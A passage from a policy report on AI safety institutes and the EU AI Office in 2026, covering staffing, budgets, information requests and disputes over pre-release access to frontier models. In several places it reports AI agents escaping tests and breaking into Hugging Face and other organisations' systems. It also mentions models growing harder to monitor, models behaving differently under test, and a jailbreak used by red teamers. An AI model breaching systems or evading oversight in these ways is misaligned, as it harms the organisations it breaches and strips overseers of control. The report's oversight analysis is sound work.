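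The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office as a whole. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported the expansion as if it were already under way, but according to Soares the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have only 76 people.

Dagens PS blames the AI Office's slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match the salaries AI companies offer. The safety unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025, while it was preparing the code of practice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole Office, ran the unit in the meantime.

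In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on telecommunications policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, so the unit needs to get its technical expertise from other people. Much of his job is to get decisions through the Commission, and his long career there may help with that.

The Office gets some of that expertise from outside. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, from the Scientific Panel or elsewhere, to carry out evaluations on its behalf, so the Office would not need to employ a specialist in every subject. It could, for example, bring in biologists for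 a few weeks to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen.

But Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of them may depend on developers for work, as in South Korea. The Office also needs permanent staff who can set the contractor's task and defend the result if the developer disputes it.

In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise. It had gained the right to demand access to closed models before it had a finished facility for examining them. Its staff could test a model on the developer's computers, but the developer might then be able to watch what they tried.

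### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had already told journalists about the requests by then.

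The Office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking how they protected their models, whether they used outside experts to evaluate them, and how they monitored them after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training material. The Office therefore asked most of the companies about copyright rather than dangerous capabilities.

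Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but the Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. It is not entirely clear whether a model provider could have ignored the August letters. Virkkunen says the companies replied, so this has not mattered so far.

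She gave that account in Lisbon in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office was still analysing the answers more than two months after asking the questions. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about a series of incidents in which their models had escaped from tests.

In the best-known case, in July, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Australian government waited almost three months for OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. EU law required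 companies to report incidents, and they knew which office to contact, which may explain some of the difference.

The duty has not kept the Commission fully informed. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

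As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order or a fine. Christoph compares this with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, so four months without one is normal for the Commission. But AI developers may replace a model several times before a case of that length is over.

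Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same political family as the Commission's president, has made a similar complaint. He said the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes and that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined researchers and campaign groups in an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

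The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. After it fined Google €890 million in July under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, sees a risk that Washington will treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business. Most of the companies the safety unit monitors are American, so using its strongest powers also carries the most political risk.

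### What the Act covers and what the Office can check

The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, said this made enforcement unclear. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, since a model confined to a laboratory will rarely hurt anyone, but it is poorly suited to agents that can get out by themselves. The Commission seems to read the Act more broadly, since Virkkunen says the companies are obliged to report these incidents. If OpenAI or Anthropic disagreed, the courts might have to decide. One of the two models in the attack was also OpenAI's flagship, according to Stan, and the exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already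 on sale in Europe.

Another weakness is that the Office relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, such as how much computing they used and how their models scored in evaluations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. An official who cannot repeat a company's tests can check whether it has answered every question, but not whether the answers are true.

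Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks that even accurate documents leave out important choices that developers make for themselves, such as what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Suppose two companies report that their models failed a set of hacking tasks, but one allowed a single attempt at each task and the other allowed ten. The first result is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the tasks, as the Network's own exercises showed. She proposes a public list of such choices. Companies would have to disclose what they decided, but would not have to decide in a particular way. This would take few resources and help a small unit see which results to test again.

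The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic before August show why its legal powers matter. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could only welcome OpenAI's offer and keep talking to Anthropic. The British institute already had access to Mythos, although it too depended on Anthropic's consent.

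The Commission can now require a company to provide access to a model that the AI Act covers. But without enough skilled staff, it will learn little from that access, and the developer will have little to fear from an evaluation. Australia plans a regulator with similar powers and will have the same problem, with an even smaller institute.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, much as the Australian committee recommended for Australia. If the Commission sent three people to each of five laboratories, it would need 15 people, or about two-fifths of the present safety unit.

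## Who gets to test unreleased models: the dispute of 2026

A government institute without legal powers like the EU's can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Britain seems to have recovered most of its access within weeks, though few other governments had ever had as much.

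### What testers can learn from each kind of access

The simplest kind of access is through the public interface, the website or software connection that customers use. Testers can see how the product behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The British red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express. But when a model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability to help or its safeguards are blocking the answer.

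To find out what a criminal could do with a stolen model, institutes need a version without safeguards. The British institute had such versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for a test it published on 1 December 2026, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes. The models had to attack the simulated network of a company with valuable research. The institute had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. With the safeguards on, the models might have refused, and the institute would have learned little about what a thief could do with them.

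The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it suspected the models could do more. The test was easy in one respect, though, because a real company would have had staff trying to stop the attack.

Testers who have a model's weights can retrain it, study its internal workings and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot watch what they try. They need powerful hardware to do this, and good security, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Developers of closed models guard their weights closely, unlike developers of open-weight models, who give everyone this access.

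Internal documents can show what a company trained its model on, which tests it ran and why it judged the model safe. Testers can rarely work these things out from the model's answers. But documents and conversations are a poor substitute for testing the model. In April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic about its Mythos model. According to The Decoder, the talks gave the agency a useful understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it.

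A minister who announces "access" could mean any of these. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that there is no shared understanding of how much access evaluators need. The EU's code of practice asks companies for "appropriate access" without defining it, and some security researchers do not know what kind of access developers have given them.

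### From Mythos to Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic introduced Mythos on 7 April 2026, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. It gave the model to selected companies under Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The British institute received it for safety testing and published its findings six days after the announcement. On 15 April ministers used the results in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than other models.

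A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), claimed that Britain was the only foreign government with the model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a more cautious statement by a British minister, who told the House of Lords in June that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, a related model. The two statements are compatible, since the other organisations could all have been American or private.

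The American government first intervened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show it their most powerful models before any other partner. The arrangement was voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covered was classified. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 but with more restrictions, had been on general release for three days. Anthropic shut out all its customers because it had no other easy way to comply.

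Two weeks later Washington let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Fable 5 returned, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

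Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained this in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

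Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed American official said it had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with Britain's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had tested that model first.

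The request may also explain why Britain did not receive Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was working with the US government to give the model to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that it wanted official approval. But the company has not confirmed that this was the reason.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position on British testing of AI models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), American developers could now share unreleased models with the institute without getting into trouble with the administration. They were not required to share them.

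Narayan announced the next day that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but he did not list the others. This did not resolve the question of access, because Gemini is a Google model and the White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that when journalists asked about access more generally, he said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

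The December tests are better evidence that cooperation with OpenAI continued, because the company had let the institute use its models without safeguards. It is less clear whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Neither Anthropic nor the British government appears to have announced that the institute received Mythos 5.1.

On 24 October, the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is almost twice the institute's annual budget. The money will make the institute more useful to developers, but it cannot stop Washington from making the same request again.

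### What other governments obtained

Most of the other governments with access to Mythos received it to protect their own systems, not to assess the model's safety. On 2 June, the day of the executive order, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Canada's access went to its cybersecurity centre. South Korea's went to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Neither country's AI safety institute was included. The Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions gained access too, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

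This kind of access is valuable. Anthropic said in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws they considered serious. But searching a tax office's software for flaws does not show whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Answering those questions requires evaluators with the time and permission to examine the model itself.

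The EU waited longer. In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides argued for months over its type and scope. The American restrictions then complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only. By then Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1. A Commission spokesman had said in the spring that the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, according to IAPP, but the Commission later credited "constructive engagement" with the company.

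Other agreements do involve the institutes. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the American institute new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. Japan's more modest memorandum with Anthropic covers the exchange of information and good practice. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a memorandum with Australia, under which it would share findings about new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations with the country's institute, which did not yet have a head.

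South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 18 June, after similar agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to 김. The two sides planned to test models for safety and misuse in Korean, red-team AI agents and quickly share information about software vulnerabilities. But they signed it six days after Lutnick's order, and Head Topics' *미국 앤트로픽과 한국 정부 업무협약 체결* quotes an Anthropic executive who could only assure the Koreans that the company was talking to American officials about restoring access. In November the director of South Korea's institute was still calling for diplomacy to secure access to unreleased models, so the memorandum had evidently not solved the problem.

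The cut-off also strengthened the case for building domestic models. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears about access accelerated Seoul's plan for a domestic cybersecurity model. Such a model could keep protecting Korean networks if Washington cut off access to American models. But the Korean institute would learn little from it about the dangers of American models, which attackers might still use against those networks.

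RUSI expects some countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The advantage for an institute is that nobody can withdraw a copy it has downloaded. But an institute that tested only open-weight models would miss some of the most capable systems.

### Security and dependence

Anthropic restricted Mythos because it feared what the model could do in cyberattacks. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, agreed that letting defenders use it first was "the responsible path", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). The risk of cyberattacks is a good reason to keep a model from the public but a weaker one to keep it from a few government evaluators, and Anthropic gave Mythos to British evaluators in April.

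Washington's stated reason in September was to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Suppose a new model can break into software that American hospitals use. Every foreign tester who has the model before the hospitals repair the software adds a small risk of a leak. But British hospitals may use the same software, and a long American review would leave them exposed without their government knowing. An ally would more easily accept a head start of a few days than one of several months, and the White House does not appear to have published a time limit.

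The June ban is harder to defend. One reason for it was a suspected jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit. A ban on foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal from using the jailbreak, and it shut out foreign evaluators who might have helped fix the flaw.

Theft is also a danger. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. This is a strong argument against sending weights to many governments, but it applies less to testers who use a model through an interface, because the weights stay on the developer's computers. And if a hostile state may steal a model anyway, America's allies have more reason to find out what it can do.

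The main objection to these restrictions is that they leave other states dependent on tests they cannot check. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, governments do not want to rely on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. They cannot count on seeing unclassified assessments either, because officials told the US Center in June to stop publishing them. Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, concluded that "Europe cannot depend on private companies or decisions taken outside Europe", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

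The British test of Mythos in April shows why this matters to countries that had no access. Some experts took Anthropic's claims for marketing. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, pointed out that outsiders could not verify the claims because the model was not public. The British findings gave governments and companies a second opinion from a body that was not selling the model. They lost that second opinion when Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1.

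RUSI warns, however, against treating pre-release access as a mark of exclusivity. Early tests are limited, and the companies admit that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A skilled team with a model already on sale may learn more than an unprepared team with a few days' early access. Most institutes could improve their testing a good deal before the lack of early access became their main problem.

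Even Britain cannot be sure of keeping its access. Narayan acknowledged in October that a country using other people's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express.

### What institutes can tell one another

Institutes without access to a model have to rely on what better-connected ones share. At their first meeting, in 2024, the members of the International Network promised to share research and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to decide what to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes asking whether the information could be sensitive or belong to a company, and whether, if leaked, it could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

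Thurnherr thinks institutes should normally share information if the answer to both questions is no. This covers evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, testing software such as Britain's Inspect, and lessons about running an institute. Sharing it would help a new institute, such as Australia's, avoid repeating others' mistakes.

It is harder to decide whether to share test results and detailed methods. A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to design a weapon would help other evaluators repeat the test, but it could also help someone who wanted the weapon. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and, after a model's release, test results. She would not normally share pre-release results, weights, early access to models or reports of cyber incidents at AI companies with the whole Network, although an institute might share some of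 these with one trusted ally.

Thurnherr also worries that companies may stop cooperating if an institute passes on too much information. This is a real danger for an institute without legal powers.

Yet Britain published its findings on Mythos while the model was still closed to the public, which suggests that Thurnherr's categories are too rigid for models that a developer releases in stages, perhaps never to everyone. An institute can summarize for other governments how dangerous a model is without revealing the prompts or the flaws the model found. The summary would also have to explain how the institute tested the model, so that those governments could judge the result.

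Thurnherr assumed that Britain and the United States would both have privileged information to share, though she warned that this could change. By September 2026 Britain was waiting for an American review, and American officials had not publicly promised to share their results with the British institute.

Other institutes have made a simpler request, for earlier access to relevant information before the American government takes similar action again. Delegates called for this at a meeting in Seoul, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. The government could give such a warning without revealing how a model works, though it might hesitate to announce a restriction that customers could rush to get round. Even a day's notice would let an institute finish a test and save its results.

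## How the institutes compare and whether the charge of symbolism holds

Few of the institutes have examined an unreleased model. But early access is only one of the five questions in the first section, and some bodies do better on the others. The table gives answers to all five as of early December 2026. "Not published" means neither the body nor its government appears to have released the information. Britain's institute and the US Center are in the bottom rows for comparison.

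| Body | Legal basis and control | Own testers and computing | Access to models | Results for named models | Decisions that use its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government decision; part of a public agency | About 20 full-time and 10 part-time staff in February 2026; number of testers not published | Released models; memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, at least one cyber test | None known; government promised a route in July 2026 |
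| Australia | Ministerial decision; part of the industry department | Not published | Memorandum with Anthropic; compulsory evaluation proposed | None of its own | None known; would support a proposed regulator |
| Canada | Ministerial decision; part of the industry department | Not published; research council scientists do some projects | Memorandum with Cohere; negotiated with OpenAI over documents | None of its own | Minister requested a report on OpenAI; not published |
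| South Korea | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act; part of a research organisation | Six evaluators | Korean models through a state project; foreign models, apparently after release | Not published | Possibly the choice of teams in the state project |
| Singapore | Government designation of a university centre | About a dozen authors of test reports | Released models | Joint results for one named model; later scores anonymous | None known |
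| France | No legal structure; two supervising bodies | Members' staff; no separate figure published | No pre-release access announced | None of its own | Planned tools for at least 16 regulators |
| India | Part of a government programme | Partner cells; central staff not published | Not published | Not published | None known |
| China | Association of eight members; unclear link to the state | None found in June 2025 | Through its members | Members' results only, many anonymous | Some members advise the leadership |
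| EU AI Office | AI Act; part of the Commission | 38 people in the safety unit; test facility unfinished in September | Can demand access | None of its own | Commission can fine a company or withdraw a model; has done neither |
| Britain | Ministerial decision; part of the science department | More than 100 technical staff; large computing allocation | Before release, with the developer's consent | Yes | Developers try to fix faults it reports |
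| US Center | No statute; part of the standards agency | About 30 people | Before release, with the developer's consent | Yes, but told to stop in June 2026 | Nobody has a duty to act |

Of the eight national institutes at the top of the table, only Japan's has published its own scores for models it named.

### Annual funding in US dollars

Governments announce funding in different currencies and for different periods, and some of the money pays for things other than the institutes. The sums below use rounded exchange rates.

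- Britain: £66 million × 1.33 = $88 million a year.
- US Center: $10 million a year, or $15 million with half of a $10 million loan.
- Canada: C$50 million ÷ 5 years × 0.72 = $7.2 million a year. About $3.9 million goes to CIFAR for research, which leaves $3.3 million.
- Singapore: S$50 million ÷ 5 years × 0.74 = $7.4 million a year for the whole Digital Trust Centre.
- Australia: A$26.4 million ÷ 3 years × 0.67 = $5.9 million a year from July 2026.
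- Japan: ¥380 million ÷ 150 = $2.5 million in one supplementary budget, and ¥8.8 billion ÷ 150 = $59 million in the next.
- EU AI Office: €46.5 million, roughly $50 million, to set up the whole Office. The safety unit's annual budget is not published.
- India: ₹204.6 million ÷ 90 = $2.3 million, unconfirmed, for a wider programme over an unknown period.
- South Korea, France and China: not published.

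The EU figure comes from Araujo and colleagues, who also list $37 million for Singapore. This is the same S$50 million converted to US dollars.

The British and American figures are ordinary annual budgets. The Canadian, Australian and Singaporean ones come from fixed-term programmes, and both Japanese sums are one-off. The Cabinet Office lists no regular budget for the Japanese institute in its comparison with Britain and America. If Japan spread the $59 million over the three years of its roadmap, the institute would have about $20 million a year, less than a quarter of Britain's budget.

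Only Britain has a recurring budget above the $26 million a year that IFP considers necessary for a limited American testing programme. Japan's one-off sum would fund such a programme for just over two years, though only part of the money is for testing.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which criticises the institutes for neglecting poorer countries, puts their average budget at $10 million. Britain's large budget raises the average for the five bodies with a usable annual figure to about $24 million. The median is Singapore's $7.4 million, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical institute can afford.

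### Why headcounts mislead

Japan's institute had 31 staff, about ten of them part-time. If the part-timers worked there half-time, the institute had the equivalent of about 25 full-time staff, and fewer than that could run an evaluation.

Secondees also leave. If the 13 officials the Cabinet Office requested stay 18 months on average, the institute will lose eight or nine a year and have to train their replacements. Turnover matters more among evaluators than among contract managers, because evaluators have to learn the test software and how different models behave.

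Secondment does help the ministries, but the institute has to keep starting again with new people. Japan's ruling party wanted every ministry to send people partly because each needs its own experts in AI safety. An official who returns to the transport ministry after two years may be able to spot a badly tested product.

Full-time staff also do many different jobs. According to the Cabinet Office, about 90 of the British institute's roughly 200 people were specialists in September 2025. In a network like the French one, LNE and the institute may both count the same engineer.

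The most useful figure would be the number of people who spend most of their time testing models, but hardly any institute publishes it.

### The case that the institutes are symbolic

A symbolic body shows that a government takes a problem seriously but cannot examine AI systems or affect decisions about them. The first argument that the institutes are symbolic is that every country except Australia announced or opened its institute within about a month of a summit or of the Network's first meeting.

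A government can announce an institute in a few weeks, but hiring evaluators takes much longer. A minister who mainly wants something to show at a summit can therefore get most of the benefit before the institute has done any work. Still, a summit can also push a government into a decision it means to carry out. There were also so many international meetings in this period that some announcements may have coincided with one by chance.

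Outside rankings can also give countries credit for just announcing an institute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses six criteria to compare countries' capacity for safety research. They include whether a national institute or research programme exists, whether the government funds safety research and whether domestic institutions take part in international research or joint evaluations. None of the six covers whether the institute has tested a model itself or whether anyone used the result. A country could meet all six by setting up an institute and a grant programme, producing a few publications and supplying some translators for a joint exercise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also includes a row for AI governance institutes in its scorecard of countries.

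### Copying an institute

Sociologists have studied why organisations in different circumstances adopt the same structures. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that many organisations become alike as each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty. *Institutional Isomorphism*, a guide to their article from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains the three ways they said this happens. Organisations may respond to outside pressure such as regulation, imitate others because they are unsure what to do, or follow ideas that spread through a profession.

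There is little sign that the institutes are strongest where a law or a powerful partner demanded one, as we would expect if outside pressure had created them. The Seoul statement did not require anyone to have an institute. The EU's AI Act did give France a practical reason to build shared tools for its regulators, but the French institute is far from the strongest.

Imitation explains more, especially in Japan. Copying the leader is an easy way to choose a staff size when nobody knows how many evaluators a country needs. Japan's ruling party told the government to use Britain's institute as its benchmark, and the prime minister set a target of 200 people to match it. The Cabinet Office's paper gives no calculation to show why Japan needs 200 rather than 80 or 400.

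Professional contacts have spread methods as well as names. Chinese researchers use Inspect, the British institute's software, and the members of the Network have written a common guide for evaluators. Such copying saves money and makes results easier to compare.

Copying does not fully explain the institutes, because their structures differ. They have similar names, and most lack regulatory powers, but one is a university centre, others are offices in ministries, and several are networks. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism Diffusion and Decoupling* that the spread of an idea can make organisations similar but need not. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that the pressures towards similarity were more important than those towards difference. Governments copied the idea of an institute and then mostly used organisations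 they already had.

A government may set up an institute only because other countries have one, but the institute can still be useful if it has trained staff.

### Does the work match the description?

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that an organisation gains support and money by adopting a structure that others expect it to have, even if that structure does not suit its daily work. Close inspection would reveal the mismatch, so the organisation lets the formal structure and the work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Their examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates.

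This can happen without anyone lying, since staff and outsiders assume in good faith that the others are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan thought such arrangements were more common where results are hard to judge, as in schools and government offices. An AI safety institute is a good candidate for such an arrangement, because nobody can easily count the disasters it has prevented.

If the institutes were decoupled in this way, official descriptions should promise more than the institutes do, and several descriptions fit that pattern. Japan's government called its institute an evaluator soon after finding that it could not evaluate models. Descriptions of the Canadian and Australian institutes have also gone beyond the tests those institutes have published.

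The theory fits Japan's first two years less well. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Japanese institute had openly said it would not do its own research and development. It planned to use other institutes' evaluations, so its guides and comparisons were roughly what it had promised. The description stopped matching the work later, when the government began to call the institute an evaluator.

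Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupled organisations to hide data on their performance. The table is missing much of this data for the institutes. Security and commercial secrecy can explain why an institute withholds test results, but not why it doesn't disclose how many evaluators it has, how many models it tested last year and how many faults it reported. These numbers would be of very little use to an attacker.

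The evidence is mixed on the theory's further prediction that nobody will look closely at the institutes. The Cabinet Office published a harsh assessment of Japan's institute, and members of parliament in Australia and South Korea have publicly questioned how much their governments spend on AI safety. But no national audit office appears to have examined any of the institutes, although auditors could check staffing and spending without knowing how to test a model.

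Japan's frankness does not disprove the theory, because Meyer and Rowan described a similar case, in which an organisation admits that its present arrangements do not work and promises reform. They warned that this makes the present arrangements look illegitimate, so the promise cannot satisfy people for ever. Japan had begun to keep its promise by October 2026. Its institute had by then published scores for two named models.

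*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same theory to companies. It proposes that more regulatory pressure leads them to create more ethics committees and audit procedures without gaining much more control over their AI systems. Australia, by contrast, founded its institute while the threat of regulation was receding, so if the institute was symbolic at first, it was more likely a substitute for rules than a response to them.

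### What published assessments have found

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by Araujo and colleagues, remains the best starting point, although much has changed since October 2024. It compares bodies in seven jurisdictions and identifies research, standards and cooperation as the first institutes' main functions, with evaluations central to all three functions. The British, American and Japanese institutes had all announced evaluation work or plans, but only the British institute had published substantial results.

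Two years later, the US Center and Japan's institute have published results too, and several others have taken part in joint exercises. This is progress, but it is slow for a group whose main activity was supposed to be evaluation. The study was right to suggest that later institutes might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI, as the French and Indian institutes have.

Araujo and colleagues also recorded three criticisms of the institutes. The first was their narrow focus. Some researchers doubted that testing a model in isolation could show how it would affect people in a particular setting, and warned that developers could manipulate the tests. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes at least publish their priorities and explain why they chose them.

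*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* goes further, but overstates its case, in claiming that none of the Network's institutes is designed to look at systems already in use. Most of the models in the institutes' published tests were already available, and South Korea's institute plans to collect reports of AI errors and misuse from the public. But the paper does identify an important gap, because none of the institutes appears to have measured how a system that scores loan applicants or benefit claimants treats the people it scores. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks would not detect a model that refuses loans unfairly.

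Another concern was that institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies or of one another. CEPA worries that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. So far there is little sign of this, because so few institutes run their own tests. Araujo and colleagues also point out that some duplication is useful as a safeguard. If one institute misses a fault or loses access to a model, another may still find the problem.

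The criticism that institutes are too close to industry has become more important. Institutes need companies' consent to test unreleased models, which may make them reluctant to embarrass those companies. Araujo and colleagues also record a concern that voluntary cooperation could make governments less willing to regulate. They recommend more transparency, but the two institutes with the best access both keep much of their work private.

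More recent assessments focus on the institutes' lack of power. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls their limits structural, but says no other independent body has matched the British institute's access to models before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the British institute changed its mandate twice in 15 months and that Parliament had not passed a law requiring evaluations. It also calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" after the United States withdrew from joint testing.

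The apparent lack of joint exercises since July 2025 supports much of this, but "nominal" is slightly too strong for a group that produced a guide for evaluators in 2026. The same paper acknowledges that institutes can share testing capacity through Inspect without sharing authority.

### What can be said for the institutes

Youth is a good defence of Australia's institute, whose head started work in May 2026, but a weaker one for several others. Britain's taskforce began in April 2023, and its successor published its first detailed evaluations 13 months later, in May 2024. Japan's institute took more than two years to reach that stage. Canada's turned two in November 2026 without publishing an evaluation of its own. The comparison is hard on the others because Britain had far more money, but it suggests that money and hiring matter more than age. Singapore took part in a joint test within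 six months because it already had a research centre.

Small institutes also don't have to copy Britain's. Araujo and colleagues suggest that countries with strong AI researchers, such as Canada, could concentrate on research, while Japan and the Netherlands could use their place in the chip industry to specialise in governing computing power. Japan does not seem to have taken up the idea, since the Cabinet Office's long list of its institute's past and future work does not include it. *AI Safety Institutes* proposes dividing the work by region or subject.

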